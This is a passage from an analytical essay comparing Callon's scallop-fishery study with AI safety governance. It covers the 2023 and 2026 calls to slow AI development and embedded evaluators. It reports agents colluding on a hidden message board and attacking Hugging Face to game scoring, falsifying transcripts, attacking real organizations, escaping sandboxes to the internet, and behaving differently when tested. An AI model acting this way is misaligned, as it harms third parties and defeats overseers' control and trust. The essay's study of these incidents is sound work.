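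Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in tests than in use. Testers often measure hacking skills in simulated networks, and a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid elsewhere. If it is wrong, its actions affect real people. AISI could not determine how far such a belief explains what happened in its own tests, and describes the evidence as mixed.

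### The agents that found one another

In July 2026 OpenAI began a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

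An error in the evaluation gave many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and METR concluded that they took part in the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. This is reward hacking on a scale that *Concrete Problems* did not describe, and the target was a company that had no part in the test. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and still took part, so a misunderstanding of the rules does not explain it.

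The incident raises a problem for testers, who normally treat a run of 1,000 agents as 1,000 separate observations. These agents shared information and divided up work, and some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to help the others. The biologists never had to consider whether larvae in different bags were communicating. Tests of one agent at a time could not have revealed what hundreds would do together.

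Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, because they wrongly believed that the scoring would include a check of how they had reached their answers. In Callon's comparison with an election, this would be like some voters altering the ballots. The changes METR found were minor, but it had to rely heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

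METR's relationship with OpenAI is also relevant to judging its findings. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except in cases METR points out. METR also admits that it chose some wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its findings.

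The 700 agents were 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board, but a smaller share of all the agents OpenAI launched. If OpenAI launched 20,000, for example, 700 would be 3.5% of them, and a larger total would make the share smaller. Neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use. The attack shows that agents in a test can depart a long way from what their developers trained them to do, and that the usual ways of counting may miss it. Because it occurred during a test, it does not show directly that customers' systems behave differently from tested ones.

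### Ten runs out of 122

Later the same month, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which failed because a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but wrote that several had come close to succeeding.

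Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent draws from one large population of similar runs, the 95% interval (Wilson method) is about 4.5% to 14.4%, meaning that underlying rates in that range are reasonably compatible with the result. The interval is wide because ten is a small count, and it accounts only for random sampling error.

The interval is probably too narrow even for these tests. One agent left public messages and working materials that later agents found and reused, so some of the ten runs happened partly because of others. If this dependence halved the information in the sample, the interval would be about 3.6% to 17.8%. Halving is only an illustration, since nobody has published an estimate of the dependence.

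The 8.2% also mixes very different models. AISI's figures imply the following breakdown.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

If AISI had run each model the same number of times and each model's share had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 3.4%. The headline figure of 8.2% therefore depends partly on how often AISI tested Mythos 5, and no actual system has that rate.

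Even a perfect sample of such runs would be weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which suits a test of the limits of a model's abilities. The challenge was hard, and errors in the instructions sometimes led an agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had not instructed the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it thought this unnecessary for models that had been through alignment training. More runs would give a more precise estimate of the rate under those conditions but would leave the rate under other conditions unknown.

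The rate in ordinary use is probably far lower, since people rarely ask a model to break into a network with its classifiers off. AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. But in some runs the agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour. A low rate can also matter when use is heavy. If one session in 100,000 went wrong, a million sessions would produce about ten such cases, the same number that AISI found in 122 runs. A test of that size could not detect so low a rate. Even if AISI had seen no unsanctioned actions, its result would have been compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%.

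To measure behaviour in use, someone would have to sample sessions at random from ordinary use, with the normal safeguards on, and publish how many were examined and how many went wrong. Callon mentions a dispute at St Brieuc that was settled in roughly this way. The fishermen insisted that scallops travel across the sea bed by themselves, and the specialists could not persuade them otherwise until they showed them video of the animals drifting with the current. Anthropic's risk report describes automated monitoring of how its models behave when the company uses them internally, which is the closest equivalent to that video in any of these documents.

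## Two calls to slow AI development, 2023 and 2026

Campaigns have twice asked AI developers to allow more time to learn how their systems will behave in use. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful models for six months, and no leading developer did. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, and over the following months OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work.

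### Six months for everyone

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted every laboratory to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. A week later Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now shows 31,810.

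The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop all AI research or have existing products withdrawn from the market. The pause would have applied to very few developers, though it would have delayed each one's most important project by half a year.

The signatories took their best argument from OpenAI. OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading projects to agree to limit how fast they increased their compute. The Future of Life Institute quoted this and replied, "That point is now." This was skilful problematization, because it presented the pause as something OpenAI needed for its own stated reasons. But an open letter could not create the agreement among leading projects that OpenAI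 had described.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune's report appeared. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he criticized the letter for lacking technical nuance. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Altman's remark shows that a pause is hard to interpret. A company between large training runs can appear to be complying with a request to pause even if it has rejected that request.

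The letter does poorly on all four test questions. Thousands of people accepted that the world needed a pause, but the companies that would have had to stop did not accept that they needed one themselves. Each had reason to fear a competitor's next model, and the institute had no inspectors or penalties to remove that fear. Most signatories had no large model to stop training, so signing required little of them. The institute could speak for these signatories but not for the executives and engineers whose conduct it wanted to change. Two months later, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement, which did not ask them to stop anything.

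Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory work, but the signatories also wanted governments to set up new regulators, write liability rules and fund safety research. Governments could have started this work without a more capable model to study.

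### A request from inside

By the summer of 2026, leading developers had published safety frameworks, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and AI systems were doing a growing share of the work on their successors. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, appeared a week later.

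SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Amodei was one of them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

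They wanted the American government to support international work on the technology and governance needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They also wrote, in a passage that Reece (2026) reproduced on his blog, that society may need "the option to buy time". The government could have granted this request in full without shortening or delaying any training run.

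OpenAI's endorsement was just as conditional. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The 2023 signatories had quoted almost the same phrase from OpenAI, which still placed that point in the future three years later.

AI companies compete to employ the 2026 signatories, which gave them an advantage that most of their predecessors lacked. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but an employer plausibly listens more carefully to its own engineers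 than to a petition.

People also meant different things by "pacing". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified capability level. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have, while training and technical progress continue. A regulator following the first definition might have to forbid a training run that the second would allow.

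### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI had begun to stop some work before the letter appeared. It says that immediately after the Hugging Face incident it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code. It also says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training.

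On 18 August OpenAI gave more detail. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff tested and strengthened the research environments. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later said it restarted the largest run on 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

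OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of agents then tried to break out of the restricted environments, and some succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October. It now bars internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

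Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorized. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a new date.

Anthropic's longest delay became widely known on 30 November. The company put off pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a vast body of text, by at least six weeks for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He also announced an experimental rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model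 that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models.

| Company | Work held back | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Resumed; largest planned run restarted 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Described as temporary |
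| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Resumed without internet access |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of the next frontier model | November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic may extend it |

OpenAI's two training pauses add up to about 25 days, roughly a seventh of what the 2023 signatories requested. Anthropic's six weeks would be less than a quarter. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the commercial risk, but six weeks is short compared with the extra year or two that he wrote in September would greatly benefit alignment research.

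### Evaluators inside the building

A company can slow down more safely if it can see that its rivals are doing the same. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps towards that in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the same access as an employee, to check whether it kept its commitments and to report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

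Anthropic committed itself only to giving outside evaluators permanent access, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators permanent access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

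Anthropic kept much of its promise within five weeks. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in defined categories, and METR may publicly object to the redactions.

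Both companies had earlier sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. The first results, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a sensible reason, particularly for a company that wants to slow the race, but it leaves the public to take METR's word for the conclusions.

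There is less evidence about OpenAI's pledge. METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems in October, so outsiders were doing some serious work there. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but concludes that neither has given them the full access an employee would have.

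The evaluators are the nearest thing to Callon's collector in either attempt. They stand between a company and the temptation to describe its own work too favourably, and they could eventually confirm to one company that another had stopped. They can't do that yet, because the companies have no agreement with each other to check. They also can't stop a training run, and the companies choose who evaluates them.

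### Who declined

Mark Zuckerberg did not accept that the industry needed to slow down together. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article scornful of Amodei's plan, he told the companies to police themselves without forming a cartel or asking anyone's permission. He also said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Google appears to have kept up its pace, although some of its employees had signed the July letter. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November.

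President Trump was the most important person to refuse the employees' request, which they had addressed to his government. In September he dismissed the idea of pacing, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", and on the 29th, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies the same day. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They promised internal controls and outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It gave some official support to Amodei's proposal for evaluators but none to his proposal to limit the rate of progress, so Meta could sign without contradicting Zuckerberg.

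After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the US government also announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei praised the channel as a step towards international coordination, but a government can report an incident without agreeing to limit anyone's training. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says any slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands.

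Others thought the plan was too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that after Amodei's second essay, Representative Greg Casar promoted a bill he had written with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he outlines a law that would be stricter than anything Anthropic now does voluntarily. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor, compared with 14 days at Anthropic now, and regulators could block training or release.

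### What had changed since 2023

The four questions have better answers in 2026. The heads of two leading companies said that safety work needed more time than competition allowed, which neither had conceded in 2023. Acceptance was far from general, since Zuckerberg and Trump rejected the idea, but the people who accepted it now included some who could stop a training run.

Unlike the fishermen's delegates at St Brieuc, the companies also gave something up. They lost weeks of training on models they expected to sell, and Anthropic let outsiders see information it would not show the public.

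Competition from other labs' next models was still the main pressure against a slowdown, though. Altman's and Amodei's companies both kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Freedom Bunker reports that it released two more powerful models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Anthropic's head of product management for research told CNBC. The releases are consistent with Amodei's definition of pacing, so that definition leaves much of the competition between labs in place.

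Like the 2023 signatories, the 1,200 employees did not succeed in speaking for people outside their own group. Their government offered a voluntary accord, and Google did not visibly slow down. Amodei had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Only two companies clearly did, the one it had happened to and one that had had similar incidents.

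The 2026 call did better partly because it asked for less. The signatories of 2023 wanted all the leading developers to stop at once for a fixed period, so each could see exactly what it would lose. In 2026, employees asked for an option to stop, and the companies chose what to stop and when to restart. This made agreement easier, but it also let the companies largely decide what they had agreed to. The other large difference was that by 2026 an AI system had broken into another company's computers, so people no longer had to imagine such an event.

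### Whether it would have happened anyway

Perhaps the advocates had little to do with this. A software company whose product breaks into other companies' systems will normally take it offline and repair it, if only because its lawyers insist. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and some of them might have grounds to sue. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) places the August changes in a period of growing outside scrutiny.

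This explains the timing of OpenAI's pauses well. Both began when its agents escaped, and the second ended once OpenAI had fixed the problems it found. Meta's delay also fits this explanation, since Zuckerberg held back a model for safety and security reasons while rejecting a joint slowdown.

The breach explains only part of what OpenAI did in August. The company also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and it kept its largest run on hold partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Fixing the breach alone would not have required evidence about what its models were inclined to do. The safety field had supplied that concern, the idea of a threshold and many of the people who investigated the July attack. The field probably had more influence on what OpenAI did during the pause,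 and what it required before restarting, than on the decision to pause.

Commercial timing is a stronger rival explanation for Anthropic's conduct. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone helps preserve the leader's position. This motive does not explain why Anthropic would delay its own model, because a company that stops alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

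Other commercial motives might explain the delay. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic had already disclosed it in its share prospectus in late October, describing it as protection against theft of its model weights. Any company would want to protect its most valuable property shortly before asking investors for money. Amodei gave a fuller explanation, which included alignment and the pace of AI, eleven days after the shares began trading. A critic quoted in the same article suspects that Anthropic missed its schedule and then called the delay restraint.

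The prospectus is good evidence that the delay was real, because a company that misleads investors risks being sued. It is weaker evidence of the motive. METR's team inside Anthropic might be able to settle the critic's suspicion by checking when the company set the original date, who moved it and what reasons they gave at the time. Evaluators could usefully publish these findings, which would reveal little that could help a competitor train a model.

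January will be a harder test. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. If it waits with no breach to repair, while its rivals release new models, security failures and commercial timing will no longer explain its conduct very well. If pretraining starts in January as planned, the delay will fit both accounts.

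## Where the scallop study fits AI safety and where it does not

Callon argues that a party's interests are often among the things in dispute, and that they take shape as the dispute goes on. For example, when EDF, the French electricity company, announced that the end of the twentieth century would bring more electric vehicles, nobody could say what the carmaker Renault wanted. Callon's argument transfers well to AI safety. In 2014 nobody could have said whether an AI company wanted outsiders to inspect its work. By October 2026 Anthropic had let METR's evaluators into its offices, after years of dealings with people who argued that it should.

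Other findings from the scallop study also fit AI safety. Delegates' consent did not bind those they represented. One American government signed the Bletchley declaration, but the next refused to sign in Paris. Small numbers of signatures or test runs stood for large populations. Successes were reversed, as when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team. Callon wrote that the alliances in the bay proved stable "only for a certain location at a particular time", and the same is true of many promises by AI companies.

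But all of this could also happen in a trade union drive or a vaccination campaign, so it is weak evidence that AI safety resembles a scallop fishery in particular. The differences between the two are more useful because they affect what an observer can conclude.

### Whom to follow

Callon follows one team of three researchers and treats them as the prime movers of his story. He says that where they came from and why they acted matter little at that point. This works because they had one project and one question.

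AI safety had many groups with different aims, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development, to Anthropic, which holds that a careful developer has to stay near the frontier. An observer looking for a single translation will therefore find a different one depending on where the story begins. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, and the table gives one interpretation of how that event might look from four starting points.

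| Starting point | What others must pass through | How the withdrawal looks |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2016 | Safety research by respected machine learning researchers | A side issue, since the research goes on |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | A pause that every leading developer observes | Dissidence |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Safety work by a developer that can build the most capable models | A change of equipment, like moving the collectors to calmer water |
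| Distributed AI Research Institute | The consent of the communities that AI systems affect | A quarrel between parties who never asked for that consent |

Callon offers no rule for choosing among these. An observer can at least specify whose programme they mean before calling it a success, and check whether its success was a defeat for another group. The 2015 letter suited Open Philanthropy's later plans, but it was a poor result for anyone who thought, as Bostrom did, that control had to come first.

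### Biologists with boats

Callon's biologists never went into the scallop trade. Several of the people who warned about AI went on to build it.

In January 2015, in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk pledged money for safety research. That December he and Sam Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory whose backers pledged $1 billion. Its founders said they wanted advanced AI to benefit humanity as a whole, and that the laboratory would not need to earn a return. Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors a limited profit, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

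Anthropic began in a similar way in 2021. Its founders were former OpenAI staff, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who had written *Concrete Problems* with four other people. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped pay for the Puerto Rico conference, led its first large investment round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose donations later worried Shazeda Ahmed, led the next round.

In Callon's study, the researchers try to come between the fishermen and the next catch. AI safety researchers who run AI companies have their own interest in building the next model. An observer then has to examine these researchers, who are recruiting others, as Callon examined the fishermen, by asking what they agreed to and whether they kept to it when a competitor went ahead.

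The founders' history also weakens the best evidence of enrolment. The safeguards that Anthropic switched on in 2025 are the clearest case of an AI company accepting a burden to fill a role that advocates had proposed. But Anthropic's founders already shared many of the advocates' concerns, so the safeguards show that some advocates kept a burdensome promise of their own. They are weaker evidence that advocates can recruit a company that began without them. Meta is a better test of that, but it provides little evidence. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model for safety reasons, but he rejected any joint slowdown. Anthropic's safeguards are still some evidence of enrolment, because its founders had to persuade investors, customers and employees who had no part in founding the company.

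A harsher reading is that the safety advocates added to the AI development they were worried about, as if Callon's researchers had brought more fishing boats into the bay. OpenAI and Anthropic released systems that other developers hurried to match. Their founders could answer that somebody else would have built such systems anyway, and with less care. Callon's scheme cannot settle this, because it describes what people did and gives no way to estimate what would have happened if the founders had not built these systems.

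Unlike fishermen, AI companies also create what they sell. A crew can take too many scallops but cannot alter the species, so a larva caught in 1973 is a fair guide to how larvae attach themselves in 1975. A developer can retrain a model after a bad test, but it also replaces its models often, so a result for one may not apply to the next. The company that reports on a model's behaviour is usually the one that produced it, whereas the biologists at St Brieuc reported on animals that nobody had designed.

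### No falling catch

The biologists could show the fishermen a curve of the declining stock and point to Brest, where the fishery had almost disappeared. A fisherman who distrusted the curve could compare this year's landings with last year's.

AI safety advocates had no equivalent of the declining scallop stock to plot. A company can earn more as its models become more capable, so its accounts need not worsen as the danger, if there is one, increases. Advocates could plot computing power or test scores, but these rising curves showed that AI systems were improving, and advocates needed a further argument to link that improvement to harm.

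Advocates filled the gap with thought experiments, historical comparisons and lists of names. This may be why signatures have mattered so much more in AI safety than at St Brieuc. People who can't check a trend look at who else is worried. The disadvantage is that the case then depends on its spokespersons. At St Brieuc, the catch would still have been falling if a fishermen's delegate had lost his seat. But when the United States changed its government, the official view of AI risk changed too, and advocates had no comparable series of figures to cite against the change.

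The two cases also differ in who bears the harm. The biologists told the fishermen that overfishing would ruin them. A company that releases a dangerous system may mainly hurt people who have never dealt with the company, and the harm reaches everyone, including the company's owners, only in the most extreme cases. Advocates who appeal to a company's long-term interest therefore have some reason to emphasize extinction. Those who emphasize smaller disasters, which may not hurt the company much, have more reason to ask for laws.

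The closest equivalent in AI safety to a bad scallop catch was the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Anyone could understand it without a theory of superintelligence, and the pauses at OpenAI followed it. But it was a single event, while the scallop catch at Brest had fallen over many years, so that decline was much harder to dismiss as an accident.

### Systems that learn from what people write about them

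Scallops attach themselves the same way whether or not a biologist has published a paper about it. The philosopher Ian Hacking used a similar contrast to separate people, who may change when they learn how others classify them, from things such as quarks, which do not. AI systems are hard to place in either group, even without assuming that they are aware of anything. Their training data can include safety papers and descriptions of tests, and some systems behave differently when they recognize a test.

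An empty collector was a check on the biologists' theory because the larvae could not have learned the theory and changed their behavior to fit it. A good score on a safety test is a weaker check because the model may only have learned what tests look like. Generalized symmetry describes the scallops and the models in one vocabulary, so an observer who applies it has to remember that a model, unlike a larva, can also "accept" its role by recognizing the test.

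Models also make statements about themselves, but training shapes those statements, so they are partly the developer's. For example, Claude reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment, but Anthropic both speaks for Claude and trained it. The review can still be useful, because if Claude points out a mistake in the reasoning, readers can check the point for themselves. But they should not treat the review as independent testimony.

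### No second season

After a bad season, the researchers Callon studied redesigned their gear and tried again. But many people in AI safety think the most important failure would allow no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people have to align a dangerously capable system on the first critical try, because a failure at that level would kill everyone. Bostrom had similarly argued that the first superintelligence needed a good goal from the start.

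Paul Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people must get the first critical try right, but disagreed that they could learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. He said the two claims were easy to confuse. In the scallop study's terms, he thinks there are many small seasons before the one that counts, and that the small ones are worth studying. The disagreement depends on how closely a weaker system's failures resemble those of a much stronger one. Bostrom's treacherous turn is a reason to expect little resemblance. The training results of Chen and colleagues carried over to somewhat larger models, which is modest evidence of a closer resemblance.

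This changes what people can learn from dissidence. At St Brieuc it was useful because everyone was still there the next year to act on it. If Yudkowsky is right, the dissidence that matters most would come too late for anyone to use, so advocates have to obtain commitments before the event. Such commitments are the hardest to rely on, as the fishermen's delegates and Anthropic's pledge to pause both showed. Believing there will be no second chance therefore pushes advocates towards the kind of agreement that broke down in Callon's study. Small, early sacrifices, such as safeguards on a model already for sale, are a better sign of what a company will do later than such commitments, but they don't guarantee it.

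### What a sociologist can know about a scallop

Callon wrote that establishing whether larvae anchor requires the complicity of the scallops as much as that of the fishermen. The sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley attacked this way of writing in *Epistemological chicken* (1992). The title refers to the game of chicken, in which people dare one another to stay longest in front of oncoming traffic. Collins and Yearley thought that sociologists of science were similarly daring one another to take ever more radical positions.

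Collins and Yearley objected that a sociologist could know what the scallops contributed only by being as competent a marine biologist as the biologists, or by taking their word for it. In the second case he can only repeat what they have said, and so, despite a method that looks radical, he defers to the scientists he was supposed to examine. Collins and Yearley preferred to explain how people come to agree about scallops without making the scallops part of the explanation.

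Latour and Callon (1992) replied in the same volume with *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, which defended two papers, Callon's on scallops and Latour's on a mechanical door closer. The charge was that the papers brought back naturalism and technical determinism, in which nature or machines settle what people believe and do. In their view, Collins and Yearley imagined a line with nature at one end and society at the other, so that anyone who moved away from society had to be moving towards nature. Latour and Callon wanted to treat settled facts about both as results of the same work of linking people, instruments and things. On this view, the observer records what happens to claims about scallops as trials, counts and objections accumulate, and does not need to know what scallops really do.

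The history of the bay partly supports both sides. Callon often says whose opinion he is reporting, and he attributes the list of hostile currents and predators to the researchers. But he writes in his own voice that the collectors stayed empty in later years, whereas the biologists reported good catches in 1975 and 1976. The correction comes from scientists, as Collins and Yearley would expect. However, finding it took no skill in marine biology, only a comparison of two documents, which is closer to the kind of work Latour and Callon had in mind.

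The same choice arises with reports about AI systems, such as OpenAI and Apollo Research's report that a model became more aware of being tested as its training went on. By Collins and Yearley's standard, a sociologist who writes that the model recognized the tests is merely repeating the two organizations' claim, and she should explain how they came to believe it. By Latour and Callon's, she should trace the claim back through the model's written reasoning, the method of grading it and the people who decided what counted as awareness, and see whether the claim holds up when other people test it. Latour and Callon's approach could tell her more, but only if she can see those steps. If a company redacts them, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, she again has to take someone's word for the claim.

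A sociologist studying AI safety has one advantage over Callon, because anyone with a computer can question a public model, while few sociologists can raise scallop larvae. But questioning public models does not give her access to the unreleased models and internal transcripts behind many of the most important claims.

### Actor-network theory and AI agents

In *A Criminology of Machines*, Gian Maria Campedelli asks criminologists to study AI agents as part of society, not only as tools. He describes their agency as having computational, social and legal dimensions. Actor-network theory suits his purpose because it gives humans and non-humans equal importance in the analysis.

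Campedelli wants the change now because agents built on recent models can plan, communicate and act in ways that older statistical programs could not, but actor-network theory does not require those abilities. If a scallop and a door closer count as actors, so does a crime-forecasting program from the 1980s. Making autonomy the criterion means that the entities are no longer equal and that someone has to judge how autonomous each one is. Computer scientists will largely make that judgement, so the sociologist again faces Collins and Yearley's problem.

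Campedelli's distinctions between kinds of bad behaviour are more useful for a comparison with the scallop study. He calls an agent's conduct deviant if it departs from technical, social or other expectations, unlawful if it breaks a codified rule, and criminal if it falls under criminal law. Callon's word "dissidence" covers all three. If one of Chen and colleagues' automated researchers resubmits an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, its conduct is deviant in Campedelli's sense. If an agent breaks into another company's computers, its conduct would probably be a crime if a person did it. Both agents depart from what their developers expected, but a regulator would need to distinguish between the two cases.

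In *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification*, Leydesdorff (2007) makes the broader complaint that actor-network accounts tell a story without explaining anything. They describe a network and then use that same network to explain itself. He prefers to treat social relations and the content of science as separate dimensions that only sometimes move together. For example, a publication can raise its author's standing in a university department while the wider field judges it by quite different standards.

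Leydesdorff's suggestion would help in studying AI safety. In 2015 advocates collected thousands of signatures, although no system existed on which to test Bostrom's claims. By 2026 researchers had observed many of the failures that he and others had only imagined, but the American president dismissed the idea of pacing development. Support and evidence had both changed, at different times and for partly different reasons. An account that uses one vocabulary for everything can easily confuse the two. It would then miss the possibility, which Richard Ngo's experience supports, that some ideas won acceptance because of how the models behaved, after years of recruitment had failed.

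### Who scrapes off the onions

Susan Leigh Star was allergic to onions. In a chapter of John Law's edited collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), she describes ordering a hamburger without them at McDonald's and waiting 45 minutes while the people around her got theirs almost at once. The next time she waited half an hour. After that she ordered what everyone else ordered and scraped off the onions with a plastic knife.

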